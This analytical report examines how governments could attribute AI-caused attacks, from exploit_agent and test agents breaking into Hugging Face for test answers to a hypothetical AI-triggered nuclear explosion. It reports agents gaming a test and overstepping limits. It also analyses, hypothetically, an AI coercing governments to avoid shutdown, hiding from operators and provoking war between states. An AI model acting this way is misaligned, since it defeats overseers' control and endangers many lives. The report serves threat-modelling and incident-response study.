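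In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that attackers were moving from simple prompts to systems of several cooperating agents. Its main example is a system the researchers named exploit_agent, which they believe was the first to run an entire cyberattack without human involvement. Records on its server suggested that it targeted French media, entertainment and education websites.

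Google blamed Russian-speaking hackers but did not name a group or a state. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that the finding rests on Russian comments in the code, including a note in a settings file telling the user to enter access keys there and not in a chat. The Italian outlet Cybersecurity360, in *Google scopre exploit_agent*, does not accept the comments as reliable proof of where the operator came from.

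Both positions are reasonable. An instruction to a user is better evidence than a stray word, because somebody wrote it for a reader who was expected to know Russian. But people speak Russian in many countries, so the instruction alone does not show that its reader worked for the Russian government.

An example with invented numbers shows the limits of such a clue. Suppose investigators begin with a 20% chance that the Russian state ran the system, 30% for Russian-speaking criminals and 50% for everyone else. Suppose also that the state's hackers would leave comments like these 50% of the time, the criminals 60% of the time and everyone else 2% of the time. After reading the comments, the investigators should be about 97% sure that Russian speakers were responsible. But the chance that it was the Russian state rises only from 20% to about 34%, because the criminals are still more likely to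 be responsible. A minister who heard "97% Russian" could easily take it to mean the Russian state.

Three days later the same Google unit named a Russian espionage group, which it calls COLD RELIC, as having broken into one organisation and then posed as its staff to deceive others, according to Help Net Security's *Russian spies turn one cloud breach into a stepping stone* (2026). The group often puts the name of an earlier victim into the web links it sends to the next one. A link from the second break-in referred to the first victim, which connected the two cases even though the intruders had tried to delete evidence of the first.

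This clue is much stronger than the language used, since an imitator would need to know both the group's habits and its earlier victim. The group's link to the Russian state comes from a separate assessment by the US Department of Justice that the group operates within the FSB, Russia's security service. The attribution therefore requires two inferences, from the break-in to the group and from the group to its employer. Identifying who approved the operation would require a third.

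The clues from these cases differ in how far each one can take an investigator.

| Clue | Where it appeared | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and number of actions | Hugging Face | Software was acting largely by itself | Who started it, and why |
| Language of comments and settings | exploit_agent | Russian speakers probably set it up | Whether they work for a state |
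| Reference to an earlier victim | COLD RELIC | One group did both break-ins | Who approved them |
| Name of a server | Hugging Face | Traffic went through OpenAI's systems | Whether an intruder had taken them over |
| Same credentials in two investigations | Hugging Face and OpenAI | Both companies were investigating one attack | Whether anyone ordered it |
| The operator's own records | OpenAI, Anthropic | Which model acted and what people had asked of it | Whether the operator is honest |

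Of these, only the operator's records can directly show what orders were given. Exploit_agent combined models hosted by AI companies with others that ran on the attackers' own machines. No outside company has a record of what users asked the models on those machines.

The phrase "without a human in the loop" is confusing here because it fits both exploit_agent and the agents that attacked Hugging Face. People built exploit_agent to attack websites, and it did so without asking them to approve each step. The other agents were in a test set up by OpenAI's staff, and they attacked Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test. The two kinds of attack look much the same to the victim, so investigators reading the log would be left with whatever suspicion they started with.

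### A name for the unordered attack

The US government had an official term for such cases by the autumn. On 16 October the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI, because an executive order requires it.

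NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's rules, controls or security measures. The actions need not affect anyone outside the company or involve hacking. Moving physical machinery or making a payment without permission would count. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

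The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system is the target. This matters for attribution because a victim can see what happened to its own systems, but only somebody with access to the source can establish what instructions the agent had. On 16 July Hugging Face knew that it had suffered a cybersecurity incident but could not tell that it was also a control incident.

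"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an attacker hides commands in material that an agent will read, or plants a hidden trigger in the model beforehand, the agencies treat the result as instructed. This is sensible because there is then a person to find. But an operator can't truthfully say that its agent acted alone until it has ruled out outside control. A third party that wanted a war would have good reason to prefer this method, and the operator's records might at first suggest an accident.

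The evidence practices in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* would help with this. It recommends that companies keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, including the agent's reasoning and the actions the system refused. It also recommends that people verify the key facts and that investigators cross-check them with AI models from outside the agent's own family. The Mitiga co-founder adds that victims should keep their own logs out of the agent's reach and treat the agent's account of itself as a claim to be checked.

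The agencies want companies to notify everyone whose systems an AI agent compromised, including third parties that it only passed through. They also want companies to meet their legal duties to report to CISA and the police, and then to volunteer details of control incidents and near-misses to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. These reports should focus on the unauthorised actions and why they happened. They would help a wrongly suspected government only if American officials passed them on.

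The 1971 agreement between Washington and Moscow is stricter than the 2026 practices, which are voluntary, because it requires each side to notify the other even before anyone knows the cause. The Mitiga co-founder also points out that the practices are addressed mainly to organisations that train or test agents, and none of the victims on his list was doing so when an agent reached it.

### How far the comparison goes

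The July agents were not trying to start a conflict or to make another party look guilty. Hugging Face's first account mentions "decoy activity" in the log, but OpenAI concluded that the agents were after test answers. They left OpenAI's server name in the victim's evidence and kept causing trouble until an alarm went off. An AI that wanted to stay hidden would presumably do neither, so 11 days is closer to a minimum than to a typical time for learning whose AI it was.

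The operators also came forward. OpenAI had commercial reasons to be open with Hugging Face, and American police could have demanded its records. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its main findings and worked with METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, on an outside assessment of the agents' behaviour. A military laboratory in a rival state would probably not let in such reviewers. But a government accused of a nuclear strike would have far stronger reasons to search its own systems than OpenAI had on 17 July, when it thought it might be one of the victims.

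Nobody died in any of these incidents. After a deadly attack, investigators would work much harder and have help from intelligence services that paid little attention to a break-in at a software company, so they could identify the attacker sooner. But they would also have less time. Hugging Face could repair its systems, cancel its credentials and carry on with its business without knowing who had attacked it, so the week it took to find out did it very little harm.

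## Whether a hidden AI's strike could be read as a bargaining signal

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to get test answers, not to send a message. Another AI system might use violence, as states and armed groups often have, to get something from a government, such as a promise not to shut it down. It could set off one nuclear weapon as a warning, with the aim that fear of another would change the victim's behaviour. This could work only if the victim understood the warning.

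### What a threat needs in order to work

In "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling distinguished brute force from coercion. A country uses brute force when it takes or destroys something regardless of what the enemy wants. It uses coercion when it hurts the enemy, or threatens to, so that the enemy will choose to do something. Coercion works through the victim's choice, so the victim has to know what the choice is.

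On Schelling's account, a strike can work as a bargaining signal only if the victim knows who is threatening it, what that party wants, that more harm can follow, and that giving in will prevent it. Schelling explicitly stated only the last three conditions. Early writers on deterrence assumed an identified enemy, as Blagden (2020) points out in *Deterring Cyber Coercion*. An unclaimed nuclear explosion at a military base meets none of the four conditions.

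The victim does not know who is threatening it, and its suspects do not include an AI that no government has heard of.

The victim also doesn't know what the attacker wants. In *The Art of Commitment*, the book's next chapter, Schelling explained that the meaning of a threat to stop somebody from acting is often clear from its design. Soldiers stationed on a border are obviously there to resist an advance across it. A threat meant to make somebody act, which he called compellence, has to specify what to do, how much of it, and by when. He noted that "Leave me alone" is a simple demand, but an AI that nobody knows about cannot make even that one, because the victim doesn't know whom to leave alone.

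The victim would certainly fear more harm, as the players in RAND's exercises did, but mostly from the rival's arsenal, which the AI does not control. The AI may also have used its only weapon. Schelling observed that a threat to throw one large bomb is hard to believe until somebody throws it, and by then the damage is done. To threaten further harm, the AI would need a second weapon and a victim that knew about it.

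Finally, the victim has no reason to think that giving in would help. The threat "One more step and I shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will save him. Schelling thought such assurances were harder to give when the threat demands action, because the victim may expect another demand after the first. A hidden AI also lacks the long record of keeping promises that would help make its assurances believable.

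The victim might not see the strike as a threat. Schelling wrote that the same killing can be either brute force or coercion, depending on its purpose. At Verdun in 1916, for example, the Germans might have been killing French soldiers to remove a military obstacle, or to make the loss of so many sons unbearable. A bomb on a base destroys weapons and kills troops, so the victim's officers could easily take it for the start of a military campaign.

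### How anonymous threats succeed anyway

States and armed groups do coerce people without claiming their attacks. In *Can you have it both ways?*, Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024) describe a series of unclaimed strikes that Israel reportedly carried out on Iranian assets in Syria to discourage hostile acts by Tehran. They argue that usually only a few parties have both the motive and the means, and that one tends to stand out, so the victim can infer the demand from the attacker's identity. They disagree with the political scientist Max Abrahms, who holds that anonymous terrorist attacks cannot be coercive because the victim does not know how to comply.

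A hidden AI could not rely on its victim guessing correctly. Iran could guess that Israel was responsible because the two were already enemies. If the AI's victim guessed the same way, it would blame its existing enemy and infer that enemy's demands. Abrahms's objection is therefore much stronger for an unknown AI than for a known adversary.

Blagden argues that a coercer can hide its identity but must reveal its interests, because it has to demand something. A victim can then threaten those interests without knowing exactly who holds them. His example is Russia suffering a cyberattack by an unidentified NATO country and retaliating against something all NATO members value.

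If an anonymous message after the explosion demanded an end to limits on training AI systems, the victim could list who would benefit, including AI companies, a rival government and an AI. Threatening all of them would punish the innocent along with the guilty, as Blagden concedes. That might be tolerable after a cyberattack, but it would be a terrible basis for using nuclear weapons. If there was no message, the victim would have no stated demand from which to infer suspects.

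### Hide or bargain

An AI acting against its operators' wishes has good reason to hide, because people cannot easily shut down a system whose actions they have not noticed. But it cannot make a deal with a government that does not know it exists.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a standard model to show what both sides could gain from a deal. In the model, AI and humanity are dividing resources worth 1 in total. War would destroy a share d of them, and the winner would take the rest. If the AI's chance of winning is p, war is worth p(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − p)(1 − d) to humanity. These add up to 1 − d, so a peaceful deal leaves an extra d for the two sides to share.

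If an AI has a 30% chance of winning a war that destroys 20% of the resources, war is worth 0.24 to the AI and 0.56 to humanity. Any deal that gives the AI between 0.24 and 0.44 is better for both than war. But Goldstein expects that some leaders will not think of AI systems as parties they could bargain with, and will assume that humanity is certain to win. Those leaders would value war at 0.80 and offer the AI no more than 0.20, which it would refuse.

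Concealment makes this problem worse. As long as the AI hides, governments will assume it has no strength. If it shows its strength to get a better offer, it also gives them the information they need to stop it.

An AI that claims responsibility for a strike might win a concession, but it also risks being shut down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the government would believe the claim half the time and, when it did, would give in one time in five. The AI would then have a 10% chance of getting what it wants. If the claim also raised the chance of a shutdown by 40 percentage points, it would make sense only if the concession were worth more than four times what the AI would lose in a shutdown. A promise not to shut the AI down can't be worth that much, since at best it prevents that loss.

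An AI whose operators are about to find it anyway has less to lose by claiming responsibility for the strike. If the claim raises the chance of a shutdown by only 5 percentage points, a concession worth half as much to the AI as its survival would be enough to justify it. An AI about to be discovered is therefore the most likely to make such a claim, though by then investigators may have other evidence of what it has done.

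An attacker can claim an attack without telling the world. In *Attribution and Secrecy in Cyberspace* (War on the Rocks, 2016), the political scientists Michael Poznansky and Evan Perkoski distinguish public claims from private ones, in which the attacker leaves a signature or quietly tells the victim who it is. Governments sometimes help keep such secrets. During the Korean War, the United States concealed intelligence that Soviet pilots were fighting. Pischedda and colleagues recount this case and cite research on how enemies hide a dispute to contain it.

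A private message would spare the AI publicity, but the government that received it could still start a search. The AI could also make its demand without revealing what it was, but the victim would then have to guess who had sent it. Schelling remarked that ordinary blackmailers also have trouble convincing victims that they will keep their side of the bargain.

### Why governments doubt claims of responsibility

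Terrorist groups often don't claim their attacks. They claimed about 60% of attacks in the 1970s, but only 8% to 13% a year between 2018 and 2022, according to Small Wars Journal's *Claimed or Unclaimed* (2026). The rate rose in 2023 and 2024, largely because of Hamas and other groups in the fighting that followed its October 2023 attack on Israel. *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming* (Abrahms and Conrad, 2016) found that leaders also generally deny attacks that their own members carried out.

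Silence after a strike can still shift suspicion toward a state. According to the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy, Abrahms and Conrad's research showed that groups claim attacks on governments more readily than attacks on civilians. States tend to press the groups they sponsor to stay quiet. Suppose an armed group would claim the bombing of a military base 60% of the time and a state would do so 5% of the time. If nobody claims it, the odds that a state rather than an armed group was responsible rise by a factor of about 2.4. An AI that kept quiet to protect itself would make the rival state look guiltier, whether or not it meant to.

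A claim of responsibility for an attack may be false. Research described by American University (2014) lists four kinds of lie: claiming someone else's attack, blaming a rival for one's own attack, blaming a rival for an attack the accusing group did not commit, and saying nothing. A group may claim an attack it did not commit to look stronger than it is, or to deny another group the credit.

A group calling itself the Abu Hafs al-Masri Brigades claimed to have caused the August 2003 power failure that cut off electricity to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Investigators traced the failure to overgrown trees, a software fault and mistakes at an Ohio power company. Seven months after the blackout, a claim of responsibility for the Madrid train bombings appeared under the same name. Officials had good reason to distrust it, although Islamist militants had carried out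 the attack. They might similarly doubt an AI's claim of responsibility for a strike if pranksters had already claimed other disasters in an AI's name.

Investigators also have trouble choosing among competing claims. After the Lockerbie bombing in 1988, several callers claimed responsibility on behalf of different groups. The CIA thought the most credible claim came from the "Guardians of the Islamic Revolution", who said they were avenging an Iranian airliner that an American warship had shot down. The motive was plausible, but investigators eventually charged two Libyans.

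The attack on Saudi oil facilities in September 2019 is closer to the case of an AI. The Houthis, the Yemeni movement that Iran supports, claimed it the same day. American officials blamed Iran instead, and a United Nations panel later agreed that the Houthis had not launched the attack. A government that received a confession from an AI could reasonably suspect that it, too, was taking the blame for a state.

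These cases suggest that governments ask whether the claimant could have carried out the attack, has told the truth before, knows things only the attacker would know, and has a reason to lie. A hidden AI has no track record, and outsiders would not know its abilities. It could supply secret details, but so could a guilty state.

In the earlier hypothetical investigation, the debris left odds of 12 to 1 that state A's leaders, and not a hidden AI, had used A's weapon. Suppose a message with convincing details now arrives from something that says it is an AI. If a guilty AI would send such a message half the time, and a guilty state A would forge one 10% of the time, the odds fall to 2.4 to 1, so state A is still the more likely attacker. If state A would forge one only 1% of the time, the AI becomes about four times as likely as state A to be the attacker.

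The result therefore depends on how tempting it is for a guilty state to blame an AI. The AI incidents of 2026 make an AI attacker easier to believe in and also make it a better excuse for a guilty state.

Small Wars Journal notes that the first group to claim an attack gains credibility, and that prompt claims are hard to fake. An AI that waited to see whether it was safe to claim responsibility would lose that advantage.

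### What the AI meant and what governments conclude

The AI's purpose can differ from the governments' reading of the strike. The table lists nine possible combinations, which come from reasoning and not from any study.

| The AI's purpose | Governments see an AI's signal | Governments see a rival's signal | Governments see an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| To bargain | The AI has somebody to negotiate with, but the government may prefer to hunt it down. | The victim responds to demands that the rival never made, and the AI gets no answer. | The victim checks its own weapons and makes no concession. The AI has to try again or give up. |
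| To set states against each other | The plot fails, and the two states have a common enemy. | The plot is working. The victim may retaliate against an innocent state. | Nobody has a reason to retaliate, so the plot stalls. |
| None, because of an error | The victim looks for a demand that does not exist, and may attack AI systems that had nothing to do with it. | Two states may fight over a malfunction. | The reading is right, and both states can help to find the fault. |

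The worst misreading occurs when an AI means a strike as a warning and the victim blames a rival. For example, an AI might bomb a base to stop a government from shutting the AI down while that government is in a territorial dispute with a neighbour. The government might then think the neighbour is telling it to withdraw its troops. Pischedda and colleagues make the general point that what a victim thinks an anonymous attacker wants depends on who it thinks the attacker is.

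The government might then withdraw, which would reward the neighbour for an attack it did not make, or it might retaliate. Neither response would address the AI's demand, and the AI could conclude that its warning had been too weak. The usual way to strengthen a warning is to cause more harm, but a second explosion would look like proof that the neighbour was continuing its attack. It would also weaken the argument that a rival seeking war would have sent more than one bomb.

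The AI might notice the mistake and confess to correct it. But the government would already have accused its neighbour, and might think the neighbour had written the confession to clear itself. The AI would have had a better chance of preventing the war if it had claimed the attack immediately.

Anger could make a mistaken interpretation harder to correct. Pischedda and colleagues gave 402 American adults a fictional news story about a terrorist attack with hundreds of casualties, in which intelligence agencies and the media named an invented group as the probable culprit. Versions of the story differed in whether the attack hit the participants' own country or a foreign one, and in whether the group had claimed responsibility.

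When nobody had claimed the attack, 51% of people from the target country were at least somewhat confident that the group had done it, compared with 34% of the others. When the group had claimed it, being from the target country made no significant difference. People from the target country were also more likely to say they felt angry (33% against 20%), and the researchers estimated that anger explained about a quarter of the gap in confidence.

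Each version had only about 100 readers, but a 17-point gap would arise by chance in about one in 70 such experiments. A bigger weakness is that a made-up story cannot cause the anger that a real attack would. The story also never revealed who was guilty, so the researchers could not tell whether angry people were more often wrong. They suggested that anger leads people to look for somebody to punish even when an accident or a rogue agent could explain the event. If so, a victim would be slow to consider a malfunctioning AI.

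A government that correctly recognised an AI's warning might still not treat it as limited. Goldstein models the choice between limited and total war as a game. In his example, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does. If only one holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side can therefore expect to do better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

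Human enemies can often build that confidence by respecting obvious limits, such as a border, a coastline or the rule against attacking cities. Goldstein fears that an AI without cities, civilians or territory would share few such limits with its opponents. Not using nuclear weapons is one of the clearest limits, and an AI that began by setting off a nuclear bomb would already have broken it. The AI would then have trouble convincing anyone that it intended to stop there.

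### Whether an AI would want a war

Clymer's (2025) short story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* describes an AI called U3 that secretly takes control of its creators' computers and spreads abroad. U3 then uses fabricated intelligence to start a conventional war between major powers, which weakens the people who might resist it, and afterwards releases biological weapons. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, describes the story as his worst nightmare rather than a prediction.

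The motive in the story is reasonable. RAND's players thought Washington would need Chinese help to contain a rogue AI, and a war between the two countries would make that help impossible. Governments at war might also hand more decisions and computing power to AI systems. But war could work against the AI, because governments would watch their networks more closely and might isolate data centres, as RAND's players wanted to do in their crisis.

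Unlike an AI with one stolen bomb, U3 has hidden factories and human helpers in place before the fighting ends, and the war it provokes is conventional. An AI without such preparations would probably lose much of what it depends on if it started a nuclear war between the United States and China. Data centres need a steady supply of electricity and people to replace failed parts. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch company. These are inferences from how AI systems run today, and the AI's dependence would give less protection to countries that make few chips and host few data centres.

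In Goldstein's model, war also wastes resources that the two sides could have divided, but the AI is one of those sides. A catalytic AI would leave the fighting to others, so the waste would deter it only if it expected to own or use what they destroyed.

Goldstein's discussion of shifting power points to another reason for an AI to avoid war. AI systems are likely to become more capable, so an AI may do better by waiting. An AI with a 10% chance of prevailing over governments today and a 50% chance in two years should wait if it has more than a 20% chance of staying undetected until then. But Goldstein warns that the side losing its advantage has a reason to attack before the balance shifts, and that the growing side, expecting this, may strike first. An AI that expected its operators to replace it next month would have no reason to wait for a better chance two years away.

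On these arguments, most AI systems that understood their situation would have more to lose than to gain from a nuclear war. But an AI could misjudge the consequences of its strike, or cause an explosion without considering war, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without wanting a conflict.

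## Whether a rival state would be blamed and war would follow

If an AI caused a nuclear explosion, as a warning or through some fault, two governments would have to work out what had happened while they were already in a dispute. In several published scenarios, an AI sets states against each other, but none of those described below includes a government blaming its rival for a nuclear explosion that an AI caused.

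### The published scenarios

In Johnson's three scenarios for the Modern War Institute, the deceiver is always a state or a group of people using AI as one of its tools. Clymer's U3 is a hidden AI that forges intelligence, but the war it provokes is conventional. RAND's players faced an unidentified AI and wondered whether China was responsible, but the attack was a cyberattack.

Al-Sayed (2026), a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, comes closer in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*. She worries that AI agents from a careless laboratory could break into another country's military networks. Some of those networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so the victim might think somebody was attacking its ability to retaliate. She adds that the 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests Washington might use nuclear weapons in response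 to some very damaging non-nuclear attacks. An AI could therefore start a nuclear war without controlling any weapons. She raises this danger but does not analyse it in detail.

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that present AI systems could bring on a war, even without a runaway AI, by speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information.

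A case from spring 2026 fits their argument better than it fits the idea of a hidden plotter. During the American strikes on Iran, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship, with aircraft and a boarding party ready. According to CNN, officials looked closely at the intelligence behind the plan only shortly before the operation. An analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo, and the chatbot had misidentified it. The analyst had then used AI again to write up the answer as a standard intelligence report, a format officers trust.

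Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complained that the technology world was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice the incident. The claim that the report nearly started a war comes from an unnamed source, and boarding a ship is far less serious than a nuclear exchange. Still, a false accusation led to an operational plan even though nobody was trying to deceive anyone, and it was stopped because somebody checked the accusation.

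Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that concrete scenarios of AI errors starting or escalating a war are still lacking. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he says.

### One explosion over three weeks

Suppose A and B, two nuclear powers, are in a crisis over a disputed border. Both have forces on alert and missile submarines at sea. A ten-kiloton weapon from A's arsenal explodes at one of B's remote bases and kills 300 people. An AI caused the explosion, and neither government knows the AI exists. Satellites detected no missile launch. The laboratory times in this hypothetical case follow estimates by the American Physical Society and AAAS.

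| Time | What B knows | What A knows | Explanations still open | What B can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | The explosion was nuclear, and no missile was in flight | Its leaders gave no order, but nobody has counted the warheads | The start of a mass attack, a limited strike by A, another state, an armed group, an accident, an AI | Protect its leaders, call A, search for a second bomb |
| One day | The yield and perhaps the type of fuel; nobody has claimed the attack | Some depots have reported, and the gap may still be hidden | All of these except a mass attack | Make conventional strikes, issue an ultimatum or wait |
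| One week | The fuel fits A's weapons and perhaps another state's | A warhead is missing, and fallout samples match it | A's leaders, mutinous officers, thieves, an AI, perhaps another state | Demand records and inspectors, threaten a limited strike |
| Three weeks | A probably made the weapon, if B has a sample to compare; searches have found no launch order | Perhaps that software acted without orders | A's leaders, mutinous officers, thieves, an AI | Retaliate on stronger evidence, or negotiate |

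The first hour is dangerous because B fears that more weapons are coming. That fear fades as time passes without another strike, and by the end of the day B has political reasons to hurry but no military ones.

During that first hour A's leaders can easily make a mistake. They know that they ordered nothing, so they announce that A did not attack B and that the weapon was not theirs. The claim about the weapon is a guess, and it is wrong, because nobody has yet noticed that a warhead is missing, as in the American mix-up of 2007. When B's laboratories report a week later that the fuel looks like A's, A has to admit that it has lost a warhead, and B sees a suspect changing its story under pressure. A would have done better to say that its leaders had given no order and that it was counting its weapons.

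The danger returns when the laboratory results arrive, because every accurate result counts against A. B's confidence that A was responsible would rise most between the first week and the third. Many of the governments in Baxter's study had already acted by then.

The evidence that could clear A's leaders may also be slow to reach A. If a private company ran the AI, the relevant records would be on its computers, and the company might be as slow to look at them as OpenAI was. After three weeks, A's government might still know very little, and B would have trouble believing that.

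### What A's denial is worth

Suppose A does discover that an AI acted without orders, and tells B. A guilty government could make the same claim. In the invented investigation, the evidence from the debris put the odds at 12 to 1 that A's leaders, not an AI, had used the weapon. If A would be equally likely to blame an AI whether or not its leaders were guilty, its denial leaves the odds at 12 to 1.

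To change them, A has to do something that would harm a guilty state more than an innocent one. It could open its custody records. If A's leaders ordered the strike, somebody withdrew a warhead on their authority, and the records might contain that order or signs of tampering. But an innocent A has reasons to refuse. While B is considering attacking A's other warheads, the records would reveal where they are kept. They may also contain embarrassing errors unrelated to the explosion.

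A could stand its forces down, for example by sending its bomber crews home and returning its mobile missiles to their garages. A government planning more strikes would not want to do this, so it would be good evidence that no second strike is coming, though poor evidence about who ordered the first. It would also expose A to the retaliation it is trying to prevent. A could limit the risk by standing down only the weapons B could destroy anyway and keeping its submarines at sea.

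Inspectors could interview guards and examine the depot. They could also sample A's plutonium, which would mostly confirm what B already suspected. The most useful evidence of whether A ordered the strike would be in its command network, but A would be most reluctant to open that to inspectors because they would learn its weaknesses. A might accept neutral experts more readily, provided B trusted them too. A might also refuse any inspection because it suspected B of staging one of Kahn's "arranged accidents".

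B therefore has to be careful about how much it infers from a refusal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A would open its records and network 50% of the time if innocent and 5% of the time if guilty. If A opens them, the odds that its leaders were responsible fall from 12:1 to 1.2:1. If A refuses, the odds rise to about 23:1. With no other suspects left, B would then be about 96% certain, and it would strike if its threshold for retaliating were 95%.

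Now suppose the crisis is so frightening that even an innocent A would refuse nine times in ten. A refusal then moves the odds only from 12:1 to about 12.7:1, so B should learn almost nothing from it. The difference comes entirely from B's idea of how an innocent government would behave in A's place, and B's officials are unlikely to judge this well while grieving and angry.

An admission is also stronger evidence of innocence if it comes early. If A confesses on the second day that the warhead was its own, it reveals something B's laboratories have not yet found. Suppose the odds of guilt start at 12 to 1, and an innocent A would confess this early 30% of the time and a guilty one 5%. A confession then lowers the odds to 2 to 1. By the third week, B can probably prove the warhead was A's without help, so a guilty A has much less to lose by admitting it. If an innocent A would confess then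 80% of the time and a guilty one 60%, a confession lowers the odds only to 9 to 1.

Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler's novel *Fail-Safe* (1962) gives an extreme example of using self-inflicted harm to prove innocence. A technical fault sends American bombers to destroy Moscow, and the American president has New York bombed to convince the Soviet leader that the attack was an accident. This is convincing because a leader who had intended the attack would never do it, though hardly any innocent leader would do it either.

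A's denial could be dangerous for A even if B believed it. B would learn that A had lost control of at least one weapon and that an AI might use another. Like RAND's players, B might then lean towards preventive action, and want to destroy A's warheads without wishing to punish A. A would have to show that the rest of its arsenal was secure, perhaps by separating warheads from missiles while observers watched. If A's forces were already vulnerable, its generals would object strongly, because A could not use the separated weapons if it came under surprise attack.

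### After the incidents of 2026

Officials are more likely today than two years ago to consider an AI as a possible culprit. Al-Sayed describes a relentless run of breaches by advanced models since July 2026, some of which became known only because companies reported them. Worries about AI and nuclear weapons have reached Congress and several US-China summits, according to AI Frontiers. They also contributed to the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' decision to set its Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of global danger, at 85 seconds to midnight.

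But an intelligence chief could accept every one of these incidents as genuine and still find an AI-caused nuclear explosion far-fetched, because breaking into a website is very different from setting off a warhead. In the Australian case, an OpenAI model entered parts of a Medicare statistics service that were not public. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had seen any patient's records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

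The incidents also give a guilty government a better excuse, which could cancel the benefit to an innocent one. Suppose that before 2026, B's officials would have put the odds at 100 to 1 that A's leaders, and not an AI, were responsible. Suppose also that only 5% of guilty governments would have thought to blame an AI, while an innocent A would have done so half the time. If A blamed an AI, the officials would then have put the odds at 10 to 1.

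Suppose the incidents make an AI five times as plausible a culprit, so the starting odds that A is guilty are 20 to 1. Suppose also that an innocent A would now blame an AI 80% of the time, and a guilty government would do so half the time. After the denial the odds are 12.5 to 1, slightly worse for A than before. If guilty governments used the excuse only a quarter of the time, the odds would be about 6 to 1 and the incidents would have helped A. No state has been in this position, so nobody can say whether a half or a quarter is closer to the truth.

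The incidents may have a larger effect on the proof B expects. A government that blamed an AI but produced no records would now compare badly with OpenAI, which let outsiders review its findings on the Hugging Face attack. Forging the records would be difficult if other companies or countries held logs of the same events, since the forged records would have to match those logs.

### What pushes towards war and what holds it back

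The crisis would be the main reason for B to blame A, because it gives A a motive before B has any evidence. In the CSIS game, the blockade of Taiwan gave China such a motive. Bad information would make this worse. Johnson thinks leaders overwhelmed with data may take more risks, and B's analysts, working through the night with chatbots, could produce another report like the one about the Chinese ship.

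When forces are on alert, A and B have more reason to fear each other, and B's precautions in the first hour could start Kahn's chain. In a Modern War Institute essay, Johnson describes a further danger when a government has given officers such as submarine commanders launch authority in advance. A captain who had heard about the explosion and then lost contact with headquarters would have to judge alone whether war had started.

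Launch-on-warning would matter more in the following weeks than in the first hour, because the explosion would make B more likely to believe a later false alarm. Fairly good relations between Russia and the United States probably helped to calm the alarm over the Norwegian rocket in 1995, but A and B would not have good relations.

Public pressure would grow as the days passed without an answer. Smith and colleagues found that players in two of RAND's four exercises discussed how to prevent panic and, once they knew that an AI was responsible, how citizens might try to defend themselves against it. A strike on a remote base would create a little less pressure than one on a city, because there would be fewer dead and fewer pictures.

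A second explosion would probably be worse than any of these, because B could no longer be reassured by how odd it would be for A to fire only once. If A had just promised that its arsenal was secure, it would have either lied or been wrong, and either way B would have a reason to attack A's weapons.

B's strongest reason for restraint, which holds even if it believes nothing A says, is that its submarines will still be able to strike back next month. B also knows that a nuclear reply might provoke further nuclear strikes, a fear that may have restrained the CSIS players against Russia and China.

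A is not certain to strike back either. If B retaliates in the second week, A may already know that its own warhead destroyed the base, so it could recognise B's attack as a mistake and hold back. The RAND and CSIS games provide no evidence about how often this would happen.

Suppose the AI stays hidden and both sides have secure forces. Again using invented numbers, there might be a 70% chance that B blames A, a 10% chance that it then uses nuclear weapons before learning of its mistake, and a 50% chance that A fires back. War would follow about 3.5% of the time. If both governments feared losing their missiles within half an hour, chances of 80%, 40% and 80% would give about 26%. Blame is likely in both cases, and most of the difference comes from whether B can safely wait after blaming A.

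An armchair estimate like this could be several times too high or too low. The 10% is the figure most open to dispute, because no government has ever had to absorb a nuclear strike and wait. Someone who thinks no president could hold back for three weeks would put it much higher, which would make war between two countries with secure forces a serious possibility.

### The US-China channel for AI incidents

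Direct contact could help A most in the first day, when it has nothing else to offer. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed how slow ordinary diplomacy was. Before that, according to Lawfare, the Soviet embassy in Washington gave urgent messages to a telegraph messenger and hoped he would go straight to the office. Leaders later used the hotline during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

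*Call Me Maybe*, a short investigation of hotlines between states as a cause for philanthropy, found a clear theory of how they would help prevent wars but little empirical evidence that they do. It noted that the most important pairs of rivals, including the United States and China, already have them. But Beijing rarely uses its crisis links with Washington when a crisis breaks out, according to an article in War on the Rocks. In the scenario, B could take an unanswered call as a sign of guilt.

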